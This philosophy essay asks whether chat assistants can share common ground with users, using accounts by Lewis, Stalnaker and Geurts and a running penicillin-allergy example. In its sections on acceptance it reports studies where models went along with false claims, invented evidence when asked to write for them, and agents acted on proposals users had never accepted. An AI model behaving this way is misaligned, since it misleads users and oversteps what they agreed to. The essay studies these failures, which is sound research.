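Betty's joint message contained nothing that her separate e-mails didn't, but she sent it to Fred and Barney openly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) has an example in which this openness changes what people can work out. Some friends have eaten spare ribs, and two have sauce on their faces. Nobody can see their own face. The cook announces that at least one person is messy and says he will keep ringing a bell until everyone who is messy has wiped their face.

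Everyone knew this already, since each messy diner could see the other. At the first ring nobody moves. Each messy diner then reasons that if their own face were clean, the other would have seen only clean faces and reached for a napkin at the first ring. So at the second ring both wipe their faces. With $k$ messy diners, they all wipe their faces at the $k$th ring. The announcement makes this possible by letting each diner rely on what the others could infer.

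### Lewis's three conditions

Lewis had tried to explain how a situation can do this in his 1969 book *Convention*. In Geurts's version, a proposition $p$ is common ground in a group if they are in a situation $S$ such that:

1. each member has reason to believe that $S$ holds;
2. $S$ indicates to each member that all of them have this reason; and
3. $S$ indicates $p$ to each member.

Here, $S$ "indicates" $p$ to someone if having reason to believe that $S$ holds would give them reason to believe $p$. Lewis called the result "common knowledge" but later regretted the name, because the definition guarantees neither that anyone knows $p$ nor that $p$ is true.

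In the penicillin case, let $S$ be the situation in which the user's message stands in the open chat, and let $p$ be the proposition that the user is allergic. The first level is easy to establish. If the assistant has reason to believe that the message is there, and the message indicates to the assistant that the user is allergic, then the assistant has reason to believe that the user is allergic. The user also has reason to believe this, though mostly from sources other than the message.

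At the second level, the user needs reason to believe that the assistant has reason to believe it. The three conditions don't guarantee this, because the assistant might draw a different conclusion from the same message. Lewis therefore added that the parties have reason to believe they share background information and inductive standards (ways of drawing conclusions from evidence). Repeating the step gives a third level, a fourth, and so on without end. People can have reasons they never think about, so the series doesn't require them to hold infinitely many beliefs.

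Lewis gave no formal proof that his extra assumptions justify the step to the second level. Vromen (2023), in *Reasoning with reasons*, examines this gap and the attempts to close it. In Lewis's definition of "indicates", the word "thereby" has to mean that one reason for belief comes at least partly from the other. If "indicates" meant only "if … then", a message about penicillin would indicate that Paris is the capital of France to anyone who already had reason to believe it.

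Cubitt and Sugden (2003), in *Common Knowledge, Salience and Convention*, suppose that each person accepts some logic as a standard for good reasoning. A person has reason to believe whatever they can derive in that logic, and $S$ indicates $p$ to them if the logic allows the inference from $S$ to $p$. Cubitt and Sugden then replace Lewis's unproved step with two explicit assumptions. The first is that if $S$ indicates something to one party, that party has reason to believe that $S$ indicates it to the others. The second lets that party combine this with condition 2 and conclude that the others have reason to believe what $S$ indicates.

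The proof then works, but Cubitt and Sugden require the logic to be consistent, and Vromen objects that this would prevent anyone from having reasons on both sides of a question. For example, a user might write "I'm allergic to penicillin" and later mention taking amoxicillin last year without ill effects. The assistant then seems to have some reason to believe in the allergy and some reason to doubt it.

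In his own repair, Vromen treats reasons as things that can be combined. If $s$ is a reason to believe that $S$ implies $p$, and $r$ is a reason to believe $S$, then the compound $s \cdot r$ is a reason to believe $p$. "$S$ indicates $p$ to someone" means they have a reason to believe that $S$ implies $p$. He keeps Cubitt and Sugden's first assumption and derives the second, using very little logic. Let $R_u$ mean "the user has a reason to believe that" and $R_a$ mean "the assistant has a reason to believe that". The user's second level is derived as follows.

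| Step | Formula | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $R_u\,S$ | Condition 1: the user can see the message |
| 2 | $R_u(S \to R_a\,S)$ | Condition 2: the chat is open to both |
| 3 | $R_u(S \to p)$ | Condition 3: the user knows the message was sincere |
| 4 | $R_u R_a(S \to p)$ | Step 3 and shared standards |
| 5 | $R_u(R_a\,S \to R_a\,p)$ | Step 4 |
| 6 | $R_u(S \to R_a\,p)$ | Steps 2 and 5 |
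| 7 | $R_u R_a\,p$ | Steps 1 and 6 |

We get a third level by starting from the assistant's side and replacing $p$ with $R_a\,p$. The assistant has a reason to believe that the user has a reason to believe that the assistant has a reason to believe that the user is allergic. This third-level reason would entitle the assistant to say "Amoxicillin is out, then" without mentioning the allergy.

That remark also depends on background information. If the user doesn't know that amoxicillin is a kind of penicillin, the message indicates to the assistant, but not to the user, that the user should avoid amoxicillin. The allergy may then be common ground even though the need to avoid amoxicillin isn't.

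Each further level uses the same logic, but the compound reasons get longer. Vromen suggests this may be why people form beliefs to match only the first few levels. Lewis called the series "a chain of implications, not of steps in anyone's actual reasoning".

### The argument from the shared transcript

Lewis was writing about people, but one could extend his account to a chat:

1. If a situation meets Lewis's conditions, and the parties have reason to believe that they share standards and background information, then whatever the situation indicates to them is common ground.
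2. An open chat with the user's message in it is such a situation, and it indicates to both user and assistant that the user is allergic.
3. So the allergy is common ground between them, whether or not the assistant believes it.

Ahuja and colleagues came close to this argument when they suggested that the models playing *Dixit* may have had reasons to believe that the stories were shared, but not formed that belief. If the argument works, the models' poor performance on beliefs about beliefs doesn't exclude them from being parties to common ground.

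The transcript is less public than the argument implies, because the model's input also contains the hidden instructions and any notes from a memory store. These can't be common ground on Lewis's account, since the user has no reason to believe that those particular words are there. But the argument depends only on the visible messages.

A record also doesn't necessarily create common ground between its writer and its reader. Geurts asks what common ground he has with Darwin when he reads *On the Origin of Species*, and finds it hard to say. Darwin can't respond to what a reader makes of the book. A chat is written too, but the assistant replies within seconds and the user can correct it, so a chat is much closer to spoken conversation in this respect.

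The assistant still often doesn't know who is typing. If the user's brother borrows the phone and asks which antibiotic he can take, the transcript gives the assistant reason to believe, wrongly, that he has the user's allergy. This is awkward in practice, but it doesn't undermine the argument, because people can also have reason to believe something false.

Step 4 in the table is less secure because it assumes that the user has reason to expect the assistant to draw the same conclusion from the message. Long experience with chatbots probably provides that reason for a sentence as plain as "I'm allergic to penicillin". It provides less reason for "I don't think that's right", which some models treat as grounds to abandon a correct answer and others ignore.

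### Can a message indicate anything to a model?

A more basic difficulty is that the message must indicate *to the assistant* that the allergy exists, which is possible only if the assistant can have reasons to believe things. Being affected by the message isn't enough. A cold room makes a thermostat switch on the heating, but it doesn't give the thermostat a reason to believe that the room is cold. If the switch sticks, the thermostat has malfunctioned, but it hasn't ignored evidence.

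Even in a person, one belief can cause another without being a reason for it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Basing Relation* quotes a case from Alvin Plantinga in which he sees Sylvia, gets rattled and spills hot tea on his leg. His belief that he sees her helps to cause his belief that his leg hurts, but it isn't his evidence for that belief.

Suppose a nurse has the patient's message open on her screen but skims past the line about penicillin. The line has no effect on her, so she forms no belief about the allergy. But she has reason to believe that the patient is allergic, and if she hands over amoxicillin, the patient can fairly complain that the information was right in front of her. A model that overlooks the allergy in a long transcript might be like her. If so, the allergy could still be common ground in Lewis's sense despite the oversight.

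The nurse presumably has a reason because she could have read the line, weighed it against the rest of the patient's history and seen, once someone pointed it out, that she had made a mistake. An assistant, unlike a thermostat, can do some of this. It can explain why the message rules out amoxicillin and change its advice if the user adds that later tests found no allergy. However, a model that gives up a correct sum because the user sounds confident isn't weighing evidence very well, and it is unclear whether any model recognises that it has made a mistake or only produces an apology.

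Versions of Lewis's account differ in how much of this an assistant needs. Cubitt and Sugden's version requires a party to accept its own way of reasoning as a standard, and a system might follow a pattern of inference without accepting anything. Vromen's version doesn't require this acceptance, but his formulas attach every reason to an agent, and his logic doesn't settle what counts as an agent.

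Lewis held that anyone who has reason to believe something will come to believe it, given enough rationality. It is hard to see how that could apply to something incapable of belief, so the argument from the shared transcript still depends on whether assistants can have beliefs. But the argument does make the requirement easier to meet, because the transcript can give an assistant capable of belief reasons at the second level and above, even if the assistant never forms the matching beliefs.

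If the assistant isn't capable of belief, the allergy isn't common ground on Lewis's account, but the user may have no way of noticing. Every line of the table is about what the user has reason to believe, and fluent, apt replies may well give the user reason to believe that the assistant has reasons for belief, even if it has none.

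## Acceptance without belief

A doctor who suspects that a patient's "penicillin allergy" was only a childhood rash can still prescribe as though the allergy were real, because an unnecessary change of antibiotic usually does less harm than a severe reaction. If conversation likewise requires only that participants treat a claim as true for a particular purpose, an assistant might be a party to common ground without believing what its user says.

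Stalnaker calls the attitude acceptance. To accept a proposition is to treat it as true for some reason, ignoring for the time being the possibility that it is false. The simplest reason is that one believes it, so Stalnaker counts belief as a kind of acceptance. But people have other reasons. Courts presume defendants innocent to keep trials fair. Scientists adopt working hypotheses, sometimes only to prove them false.

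People also accept things in conversation that they don't believe. At a cocktail party, Alice tells Bob that the man drinking a martini is a philosopher. Bob knows that the man's glass contains Perrier, but he lets it pass because the drink doesn't matter and a correction would distract them. They could go on talking about the man with the martini even if both knew that it was Perrier and each knew that the other knew.

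Polite fictions work in much the same way. In an example from Kai von Fintel, a daughter tells her father she forgot to mention that she and her fiancé are moving to Seattle. Her father has never heard of a fiancé. Stalnaker suggests that she may be inviting him to pretend he already knew about the engagement, because she doesn't want to discuss it. If he replies by asking about the weather in Seattle, he goes along with the pretense.

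Because of such cases, Stalnaker defines common ground in terms of acceptance. A proposition $p$ is common ground in a group if everyone accepts $p$ for the purpose of the conversation, everyone believes that everyone accepts it, everyone believes that everyone believes that everyone accepts it, and so on. If $Ap$ means "everyone accepts $p$ for the purpose of the conversation" and $E^n$ stands for the levels of belief as before, common ground requires

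$$Ap,\quad E^1(Ap),\quad E^2(Ap),\ \ldots$$

*Goal-oriented Dialog as a Collaborative Subordinated Activity involving Collective Acceptance* (Saget and Guyomard, 2008) recommends acceptance to people who build dialogue systems. In its example, Tom and Laura once had lunch at a Berlin restaurant called Chez Dominique. The restaurant changed its name while Laura was away, and only Tom knows. When Laura suggests Chez Dominique, Tom says "Ok", and they will both turn up at the right place. A system that models common ground as mutual belief has to represent what Tom believes about Laura's beliefs about what they both believe, and classify his harmless "Ok" as deception. On Saget and Guyomard's account, Tom and Laura have accepted a name that identifies the restaurant for both of them.

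The purpose limits what they can accept, though. If Tom were posting Laura a letter, he would need the correct address, not just one from which she could work out which flat he meant.

### Acceptance as a policy

In 1992, two other philosophers separated acceptance from belief more sharply. One of them, L. Jonathan Cohen, defined belief as a disposition to feel that something is true, which people can't adopt at will, and acceptance as a policy of reasoning from it. Saget and Guyomard quote his account of what people do when they concede or admit a point: "I take that proposition as a premiss for any relevant decision or argument." A defence lawyer can accept her client's story in this sense whether or not she believes it.

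Michael Bratman emphasised that what a person accepts can differ between contexts, because it depends partly on what is at stake in each. Someone deciding whether she can afford to rebuild her kitchen might take the highest estimate for granted, although she expects to pay less and would say so if a friend asked. Her beliefs about the cost, by contrast, ought to form one coherent view that she holds in every context.

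Both philosophers hold that an agent accepts a proposition for reasons and could have declined to accept it. Stalnaker's definition seems weaker, since it requires only that someone treat the proposition as true for some reason. That makes it the most promising version to apply to a machine.

### The argument for including assistants

The most favourable argument for assistants runs as follows:

1. Common ground requires only mutual acceptance.
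2. To accept something is to treat it as true for the purposes of the conversation.
3. Assistants treat things as true for the purposes of a conversation.
4. So assistants can be parties to common ground.

If a user mentions a penicillin allergy and the assistant then leaves amoxicillin out of its suggestions, it seems to be doing what the doctor did. We can say this without deciding whether the assistant believes the user is allergic.

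But Stalnaker's own definition of common ground requires belief as well as acceptance. The parties must accept a proposition, believe that they all accept it, believe that they all believe this, and so on. He considered using acceptance at every level and rejected the idea. People can converse on the basis of things they know to be false, he argued, but the information about what they are presupposing must really be available to them. Even a liar needs the hearer to have what is needed to interpret the lie. So although the assistant needn't believe that the user is allergic, it must believe that the user accepts this. The argument for excluding assistants therefore applies again one level up, to beliefs about what the user accepts, which is where the *Dixit* experiments found the models weakest.

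Saget and Guyomard's formal account doesn't need those higher beliefs. If one party proposes something and the other accepts it, they have collectively accepted it:

$$\text{Done}(\text{Prop}_{ij}(p)) \wedge \text{Done}(\text{Accept}_{ji}(p)) \Rightarrow \text{CollAcc}_{ij}(p)$$

Here $i$ and $j$ are the two parties, and "Done" means that the act has taken place. A proposal also obliges the other party to accept it, propose something else or ask for a different proposal. Any system that can make these moves could take part.

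That seems too easy to satisfy, because a system can express acceptance without having the attitude. *A Benchmark to Assess Common Ground in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), which studies pairs working on a puzzle, labels messages such as "Done. What is next?" as acceptance. This is sensible for tracking a conversation, but "Noted, I'll keep that in mind" would probably get the same label whether or not the allergy affected later advice.

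A better reply is to keep Stalnaker's requirement that information about who accepts what must really be available, but to count it as available if it is in a form that guides what the system does. Experiments can test whether this condition is met without settling whether the system has beliefs.

Defining acceptance as treating something as true is also too broad. If someone ticks the "married" box in a tax program, the program calculates their tax as though they were married, but it would be odd to say that the program has accepted that they are. Stalnaker describes accepters as ignoring a possibility, and the program has no possibility to ignore because it can't doubt or query the tick. So a system accepts something only if it could have withheld acceptance.

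### Whether acceptance depends on belief

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Stalnaker later called belief the default setting for acceptance. People normally accept what they believe, and accepting something without believing it is an exception. One could object that an assistant with no beliefs would always be accepting things without believing them, and that exceptions make sense only if there are also normal cases.

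The natural reply is that a default is what people assume when they have no other information. Patients assume that a doctor who writes "allergic" in their notes believes they are allergic. Users who know they are talking to software can drop the assumption of belief without changing what acceptance is.

A deeper version of the objection, which is harder to answer, is that people accept things they don't believe because of other things they do believe. Bob leaves the martini remark uncorrected because he thinks a correction would distract Alice. The doctor treats the allergy as real because she believes that reactions can be dangerous. Cohen and Bratman both reflect this in their accounts by treating acceptance as a policy that someone adopts for reasons. A system with no beliefs would have no such reasons of its own, even if engineers could explain why it behaves as it does.

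One could answer that an assistant's training and instructions give it internal states that play the same role as Bob's belief about distraction. But on a functional account, a state that plays the role of a belief is a belief, so this answer abandons the idea that an assistant could accept things without believing anything. The argument from acceptance can still help if an assistant has some beliefs. The assistant wouldn't have to believe a particular user's report of an allergy to share it as common ground. This is an advantage because the evidence that models have beliefs is much stronger for some models and subjects than for others.

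### The veiled bribe

Geurts makes the more basic criticism that Stalnaker's account contradicts itself. In his example, a driver stopped for speeding tells the police officer that he's in a hurry and asks whether they can settle this right now. Both realise that he is offering a bribe, and each can tell that the other realises it, but neither says so. Stalnaker allows that something can be mutually believed without being common ground if one of the parties isn't prepared to acknowledge it, which seems to be the situation here.

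Geurts points out that Stalnaker also defines common ground as mutual acceptance and holds that people mutually accept whatever they mutually believe. On this account, since the driver and the officer mutually believe that the driver is offering a bribe, they also mutually accept it, and it is common ground after all.

The best defence relies on a phrase in Stalnaker's 2002 definition, which requires people to accept something *for the purpose of the conversation*. The officer believes a bribe is on offer, and may act on this belief by glancing round for witnesses. But in the conversation, both treat the question as an innocent one about paperwork. If the officer replied "How much?", he would be changing what they accept.

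On this reading, belief is a kind of acceptance in general, but someone can believe something without accepting it for the purposes of a particular conversation. This removes the contradiction, but Stalnaker then has to give up the claim that mutual belief *entails* mutual acceptance and say only that mutual belief normally comes with mutual acceptance. The weaker claim arguably fits better with calling belief a default, since defaults have exceptions.

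The defence also makes belief less important to common ground. In the martini case, Bob accepts something he doesn't believe, and in the bribery case the officer believes something he doesn't accept. In both cases, common ground seems to depend on whether the parties are prepared to acknowledge a proposition openly and build on it. This criterion is easier to apply to assistants, because it is much easier to observe whether a system openly builds on what its user has said than whether it believes it. But being prepared to acknowledge something comes close to being answerable for it, which is the focus of commitment accounts of common ground.

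### Asking before going ahead

A party that can withhold acceptance will sometimes check what was meant before going on, for example by asking which antibiotic the user means before giving advice about it. Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues (2023), in *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations*, measured how often language models do this. They took 100 human conversations from each of three collections, covering emotional support, English lessons and appeals for charity. At each turn by the supporter, teacher or persuader, they gave the conversation so far to GPT-3.5, the OpenAI model then behind ChatGPT, and had it write that turn.

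GPT-4 then labelled the human and machine messages for three "grounding acts": follow-up questions, clarifying questions and messages that only acknowledged what the other person had said. The machine messages were on average 77.5 per cent less likely than the human ones to contain such an act. The share of messages containing these acts varied a good deal with the type of conversation.

| Grounding act | Emotional support (GPT-3.5 / people) | English lessons (GPT-3.5 / people) | Charity appeals (GPT-3.5 / people) |
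|---|---|---|---|
| Follow-up question | 10.8% / 27.9% | 11.6% / 12.0% | 1.7% / 8.2% |
| Acknowledgement | 1.1% / 12.9% | 5.7% / 16.6% | 1.8% / 6.1% |
| Clarifying question | 0% / 3.1% | 0.6% / 3.8% | 0% / 0.3% |

In the lessons, GPT-3.5 asked follow-up questions about as often as the teachers did, but mostly in different places. Shaikh and colleagues measured agreement on placement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two sources agree no more than by chance and 1 when they agree completely. Averaged over the three collections, the model's agreement with people was about 0.11 for follow-up questions and for acknowledgements, and almost zero for clarifying questions. On the emotional support conversations, people's agreement with each other averaged about 0.38.

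Post-training seems to be part of the cause. Shaikh and colleagues trained an open model, Mistral 7B, on pairs of answers labelled with the one raters preferred. The longer this training went on, the less the model agreed with people about when to use grounding acts. The training data discouraged questions, which appeared in 13.8 per cent of the preferred answers and 18.4 per cent of the others. Telling GPT-3.5 to ask more questions raised its follow-up questions in the emotional support conversations from 10.8 to 42.3 per cent of messages, well above the human rate, but its agreement with people about when to ask them stayed poor.

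These figures describe models from 2023, and newer assistants may ask many more questions. GPT-4, which Shaikh and colleagues tested only on emotional support, did little better than GPT-3.5 at the time. The prompting result also shows why a higher count of questions wouldn't prove much. Like a system that never asks, one that asks at every opportunity isn't withholding acceptance because something is unclear. *Is That Clear?* (2026) warns that users who have answered an assistant's clarifying questions may feel understood and then check its answer less carefully.

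### Rejecting what the user takes for granted

False presuppositions provide a more direct test. If Peter asks Mary "How old is the king of France?" and she answers "65", he will assume that she also thinks France has a king. People often show acceptance by continuing the conversation. *Inferring Acceptance and Rejection in Dialogue by Default Rules of Inference* models common ground as a set of suppositions that stand until someone gives evidence against them, and cites an earlier description of it as "mutual absence of doubt". On this view, an assistant signals that it accepts a question's presuppositions if it answers without objecting to them.

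Lachenmaier, Sieker and Zarrieß (2025), in *Can LLMs Ground when they (Don't) Know*, used this idea to test three models on German politics. They wrote questions in German that presupposed the opposite of positions four parties had stated before the 2024 European elections. One question was whether voters had discovered that the CDU/CSU, the main centre-right group, wanted to replace the euro with a German currency, which it didn't. They collected 2,646 answers from each model and had human annotators classify them. An answer counted as a rejection if the model corrected the mistake or said it didn't know enough.

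| Model | Went along with the false claim | Unclear | Rejected it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 41.4% | 20.5% | 38.1% |
| Llama-3-8B | 31.3% | 48.1% | 20.7% |
| Mistral-7B | 64.1% | 25.5% | 10.4% |

Ignorance explains only part of this. Lachenmaier and colleagues also asked the models directly about each position six times. Where GPT-4o got at most one of the six right, it went along with the false claim on all three attempts for 85.4 per cent of the loaded questions. Where it got all six right, it rejected the false claim on all three attempts for only 52.7 per cent. So it often failed to reject a claim that it would have denied if asked directly. The researchers suspect that the models have learned the human habit of avoiding contradiction to save the other person's face.

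A defender of the argument from acceptance might take this result as support, since GPT-4o denies the claim when asked directly but goes along with it in conversation, as Bob does with the martini. But Bob lets the mistake pass because the drink is irrelevant to what he and Alice are discussing, whereas a party's position on the euro is relevant to a question about how voters reacted to that position. Going along with the claim therefore looks more like a failure to notice that the purpose of the conversation required a correction than like acceptance for that purpose.

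Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi (2026), in *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions*, ran a larger test on newer models in December 2025, focusing on reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. They built questions from about 13,000 true and false claims about health, science and general knowledge. The questions had five strengths of presupposition, ranging from neutrally asking whether a claim was true to demanding an article in support of it, with citations.

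With reasoning switched on, the models still failed to challenge 26 to 42 per cent of the false claims, averaged over the five strengths. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, and OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini left about 32 per cent unchallenged. For the strongest demands, the range was 37 to 70 per cent. Reasoning helped a little. In Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, it raised the share of false claims challenged from 68.6 to 73.7 per cent.

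The higher figures for writing demands don't necessarily count against the models. A speechwriter can draft the case for a policy she thinks is a mistake, accepting its merits only for the purpose of the speech. Sathyanathan and colleagues read 240 responses in which two of the open models had supported false claims, and found that the written reasoning expressed uncertainty in 57 per cent of them. This uncertainty could be a sign that the models accepted the claims for the task without believing them.

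However, about 12 per cent of those responses contained invented evidence, nearly always when the user had asked for a piece of writing. Drafting a speech doesn't require making up its sources. A user who asked for the article in earnest will probably conclude that the assistant agrees with it. If the assistant has accepted the claim only for the sake of the exercise, and the user thinks they both believe it, the user is wrong about what they share, as Alice is when she thinks that Bob sees a martini.

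Both experiments show that models can withhold acceptance. Unlike a tax program, GPT-4o did so in more than a third of its answers, and more reliably when it had the facts right. But neither experiment can show whether a model that goes along with a falsehood has accepted it for a purpose or has just followed the wording of the question. Researchers could test this by putting the same false claim into conversations where its truth matters and conversations where it doesn't. A system that accepts things for a purpose should accept the false description "the man drinking a martini" when the user wants to know his name, and object to it when the user wants to know whether he is fit to drive. It should certainly object to "Since amoxicillin isn't a penicillin, what dose should I take?"

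### What the user has accepted

Acceptance also has to be mutual, and users don't have to accept what an assistant says. In *When wrong LLM answers get you to the right information*, Caulfield describes showing Google's AI Mode a current advertisement for a Blu-ray player. It wrongly said the advertisement was old, and he asked why. Its defence didn't persuade him, but he learned from it that the player dated from 2017 and might not support a picture format he cared about. He treated each statement as a proposal in Stalnaker's sense, accepting some and rejecting others.

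For the result to be common ground, the assistant has to recognize which of its proposals the user accepted. Jokinen, Schneider and Mori (2024), in *Towards Harnessing Large Language Models for Comprehension of Conversational Grounding*, give an example of how this can go wrong. They had GPT-3.5 list what two people had established in a conversation about a table of data. When one person asked whether the table had a column for the type of work, the model listed that column as established before the other had answered. The study covered only two conversations, so this is just an illustration.

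Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established*, tested the same ability on a larger scale, using smaller models from 2026 such as GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. In one scenario, an assistant that handles a user's messages proposes to decline all future sales pitches without asking. The user agrees in one version of the history and moves on without responding in the other. When a sales pitch arrives weeks later, the assistant should decline it in the first case and ask the user in the second. It scores a point only if it gets both right.

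Across four models and six memory arrangements, the scores ranged from 0.00 to 0.23. An agent that ignored the user's response and declined pitches at random with probability $q$ would get both right with probability $q(1-q)$, which is at most 0.25. So none of these scores is evidence that the models distinguished a proposal the user had accepted from one the user had ignored.

The models scored between 0.03 and 0.14 even when they had the whole history, so forgetting wasn't the main problem. They were also 23 to 44 percentage points more likely to carry out an arrangement if they had proposed it and the user had ignored it than if nobody had proposed it.

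Chen and colleagues also tested whether the models applied a proposal only to the type of situation for which the user had accepted it. This is close to Bratman's point that what people accept depends on the context. Scores were somewhat better on this test, reaching 0.43 for a DeepSeek model with the full history, but many were still below 0.25.

Memory can make matters worse. When Hermes and OpenJarvis, two personal agents with their own memory systems, stored proposals that the user had ignored, they recorded 86 to 100 per cent of them as confirmed information or as facts about the user. Suppose an assistant once suggested treating a user as allergic to all penicillin-related antibiotics, and the user said nothing. A later conversation might start from a note that the user *is* allergic to all of them. The assistant would then be treating as true something the user never accepted.

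Some models did much better when Chen and colleagues gave them the missing information explicitly. With reasoning switched on, the DeepSeek model scored 0.07 when it saw only the proposals and 0.73 when labels showed which ones the user had accepted. Gemini stayed near zero even with the labels. Chen and colleagues then built a ledger that records who proposed each arrangement, whether the other party accepted it and within what limits, and a check that consults the ledger before the agent does anything consequential. When the full history was available, the ledger and check raised the DeepSeek model's score from 0.06 to 0.56 and a Qwen model's from 0.13 to 0.49.

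Real conversations are harder to record in a ledger because people often accept things without saying so. In a collection of logged ChatGPT conversations, users accepted 41.3 per cent of the assistant's proposals only implicitly and didn't take up another 24.3 per cent at all. The agents that Chen and colleagues tested responded to implicit acceptance and lack of uptake in much the same way. A human assistant can't always tell the difference either, but would probably ask before turning away someone's visitors.

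The ledger is part of the software around the model, so an assistant built this way could keep track of what its user has accepted, and act on it, even if the language model does this badly on its own.

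## Common ground as commitments to one another

The driver who hinted at a bribe chose words that nobody could hold him to, although the police officer understood them. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Geurts treats this as a case of mutual belief without mutual commitment. A liar, by contrast, can be committed to something he doesn't believe. If someone selling a car says that it has never been in an accident when he knows that it has, the buyer can still hold him to what he said.

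If common ground consists of commitments, the seller's claim can be part of it but the driver's offer can't. This account looks promising for chat assistants, because we would have to establish whether an assistant can owe its user anything, rather than what a language model believes.

### Keeping score of what people owe

Like Lewis, the philosopher Robert Brandom compares a conversation to a game with a score. Lewis's score records things like which cat is most salient, while Brandom's records what each speaker is committed to and which of those commitments they are entitled to. A patient who says "I'm allergic to penicillin" becomes committed to that claim and to what follows from it. She is entitled to the claim if she can back it up, for example with a skin test result. On Brandom's view, asserting something also commits the speaker to justify it when challenged, so the patient is obliged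 to answer if her doctor asks how she knows.

Each participant keeps their own score of who is committed to what, and the scores can differ. If a patient is committed to avoiding penicillin, a pharmacist who knows that amoxicillin is a kind of penicillin will count her as committed to avoiding amoxicillin too, even if she has never heard of it.

Brandom concentrates on assertions and on what people must be prepared to say. Geurts also covers promises and requests, which can commit people to doing things. If Fred promises Wilma that he will mow the lawn, he has to mow it, and in the meantime he mustn't say or imply that he won't.

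### Who is committed to whom

Geurts treats a commitment as a relation between two people and a proposition. $C(x,y,p)$ means that $x$ is committed to $y$ to act in ways consistent with the truth of $p$. Harris (2019) quotes the other half of the definition in *Intention and commitment in speech acts*, a critical reply to Geurts's 2019 paper on the subject. The commitment entitles $y$ to act on $p$ and to hold $x$ responsible for the consequences if $p$ turns out to be false.

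Scarafone (2021), in *Creating a Common Ground*, gives the example of telling a child "I'll buy you an ice-cream." If the child says "Yeah!", the adult is committed to buying one, and the child can protest if the adult doesn't. The child also takes on a commitment, and may have to resist having a pizza that afternoon.

None of these commitments is a state of mind. When Fred promises to do the dishes, Wilma can infer that he intends to do them. Geurts points out that the promise also makes Fred responsible for doing them, and that responsibility, unlike intention, isn't psychological. In a passage that Harris quotes, Geurts adds that people can have a commitment without suspecting it. He treats beliefs and intentions as commitments people have to themselves, written $C(x,x,p)$. A system without beliefs would lack these private commitments, but that wouldn't rule out commitments to others.

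Geurts distinguishes promises from assertions by whether $p$ is one of the speaker's goals. The container view couldn't make this distinction. If Fred says "I'll be home late" as a forecast, he is committed to its being true, but if he promises to be home by six, he is committed to that as a goal.

### What the recipient has to do

The philosopher Margaret Gilbert writes that a promise also requires the recipient to do "something of an accepting rather than a rejecting". Suppose Fred says "I'll mow the lawn" and Wilma answers that he must be joking, since he has never mowed it. Fred may have made a promise in some sense, but he hasn't acquired a commitment that Wilma can hold him to. Gilbert thinks the reply "I hear you" wouldn't be enough either. The recipient needn't say anything, though, and people usually assume that a promise has taken effect unless someone objects.

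Geurts extends this idea to all commitments and calls it acceptance. Stalnaker uses the same word for treating something as true, so ratification is a safer name. In symbols, $y$ ratifies $x$'s commitment to $p$ if

$$C(y,x,C(x,y,p))$$

Ratifying a commitment is different from sharing it. Fred tells Barney that he saw a squirrel on the roof, and Barney replies, "Are you sure? I've never seen any squirrels in our neighbourhood." Barney goes along with Fred's being committed to the squirrel but doesn't commit himself to it. They share the commitment only if it runs both ways:

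$$C(x,y,p) \text{ and } C(y,x,p)$$

### From shared commitment to common ground

Geurts suggests three principles that commitments plausibly obey:

- Closure: if $p$ entails $q$, and $C(x,y,p)$, then $C(x,y,q)$.
- Stacking: if $C(x,y,p)$, then $C(x,y,C(x,y,p))$.
- Acceptance: if $C(x,y,p)$, then $C(y,x,C(x,y,p))$.

Closure and stacking would be implausible for beliefs, because people don't believe everything that follows from what they believe. But people can have commitments they have never thought about. Someone who signs a lease without reading it, for example, is still bound by its terms. Acceptance turns Gilbert's point into the general rule that nobody can have a commitment to another person unless that person ratifies it.

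Mutual commitment has levels, just as mutual belief does. Let $M_1(p)$ mean that $x$ and $y$ share a commitment to $p$. The higher levels follow the rule

$$M_{n+1}(p) = M_1(M_n(p))$$

and two parties are mutually committed to $p$ if every level holds. Geurts then states two theorems:

1. $x$ and $y$ share a commitment to $p$ if and only if they are mutually committed to $p$.
2. $C(x,y,p)$ holds if and only if $x$ and $y$ are mutually committed to $C(x,y,p)$.

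According to the first theorem, two parties who share a commitment automatically have common ground. This makes common ground much easier to come by than on a mentalist account, where two people can have the same belief without knowing it. According to the second theorem, even when only one party has a commitment, it must be common ground that they have it.

Geurts writes that the first theorem follows from Acceptance alone. The table shows a derivation of the second level, $M_2(p)$, using his definitions in the encyclopedia.

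| Step | Formula | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $C(x,y,p)$ | Given: the commitment is shared |
| 2 | $C(y,x,p)$ | Given: the commitment is shared |
| 3 | $C(y,x,C(x,y,p))$ | Acceptance, from step 1 |
| 4 | $C(x,y,C(y,x,p))$ | Acceptance, from step 2 |
| 5 | $C(x,y,C(x,y,p))$ | Stacking, from step 1 |
| 6 | $C(y,x,C(y,x,p))$ | Stacking, from step 2 |
| 7 | $C(x,y,M_1(p))$ | Conjoining steps 4 and 5 |
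| 8 | $C(y,x,M_1(p))$ | Conjoining steps 3 and 6 |

Steps 7 and 8 together are $M_2(p)$. Repeating the argument with $M_1(p)$ in place of $p$ gives the third level, and so on without end. So the theorem holds, but besides Acceptance it needs stacking at steps 5 and 6 and the assumption that someone committed to two claims is committed to their conjunction. Geurts doesn't list that assumption, and his closure principle covers only what follows from a single claim.

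A small possible-worlds model shows that Acceptance can't yield stacking, even indirectly. The model has four worlds, with $p$ false only in world 3, and each party is committed in a world to whatever is true in all the worlds their arrows reach from it. Both parties have an arrow from every world to world 4, and $x$ also has arrows from world 1 to world 2 and from world 2 to world 3. Acceptance, closure and conjoining hold in this model, and in world 1 both parties are committed to $p$. But the second level fails in world 1, because one of $x$'s arrows leads to world 2, where $x$ isn't committed to $p$, so $x$ isn't committed in world 1 to being committed to $p$.

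Geurts's claim does fit the definition he used earlier. Semeijn reports in *Common ground: In sensu composito or in sensu diviso* that the parties' commitments alternate in Geurts's 2019 paper. Each is committed to $p$, each is committed to the other's being committed to $p$, and so on. Scarafone gives the same alternating chain from a 2020 text. The chain's second level consists only of steps 3 and 4, and applying Acceptance to those steps gives the third level. Presumably Geurts changed the definition in the encyclopedia to match the ones for belief and reasons to believe, and kept a remark that was true of the old one.

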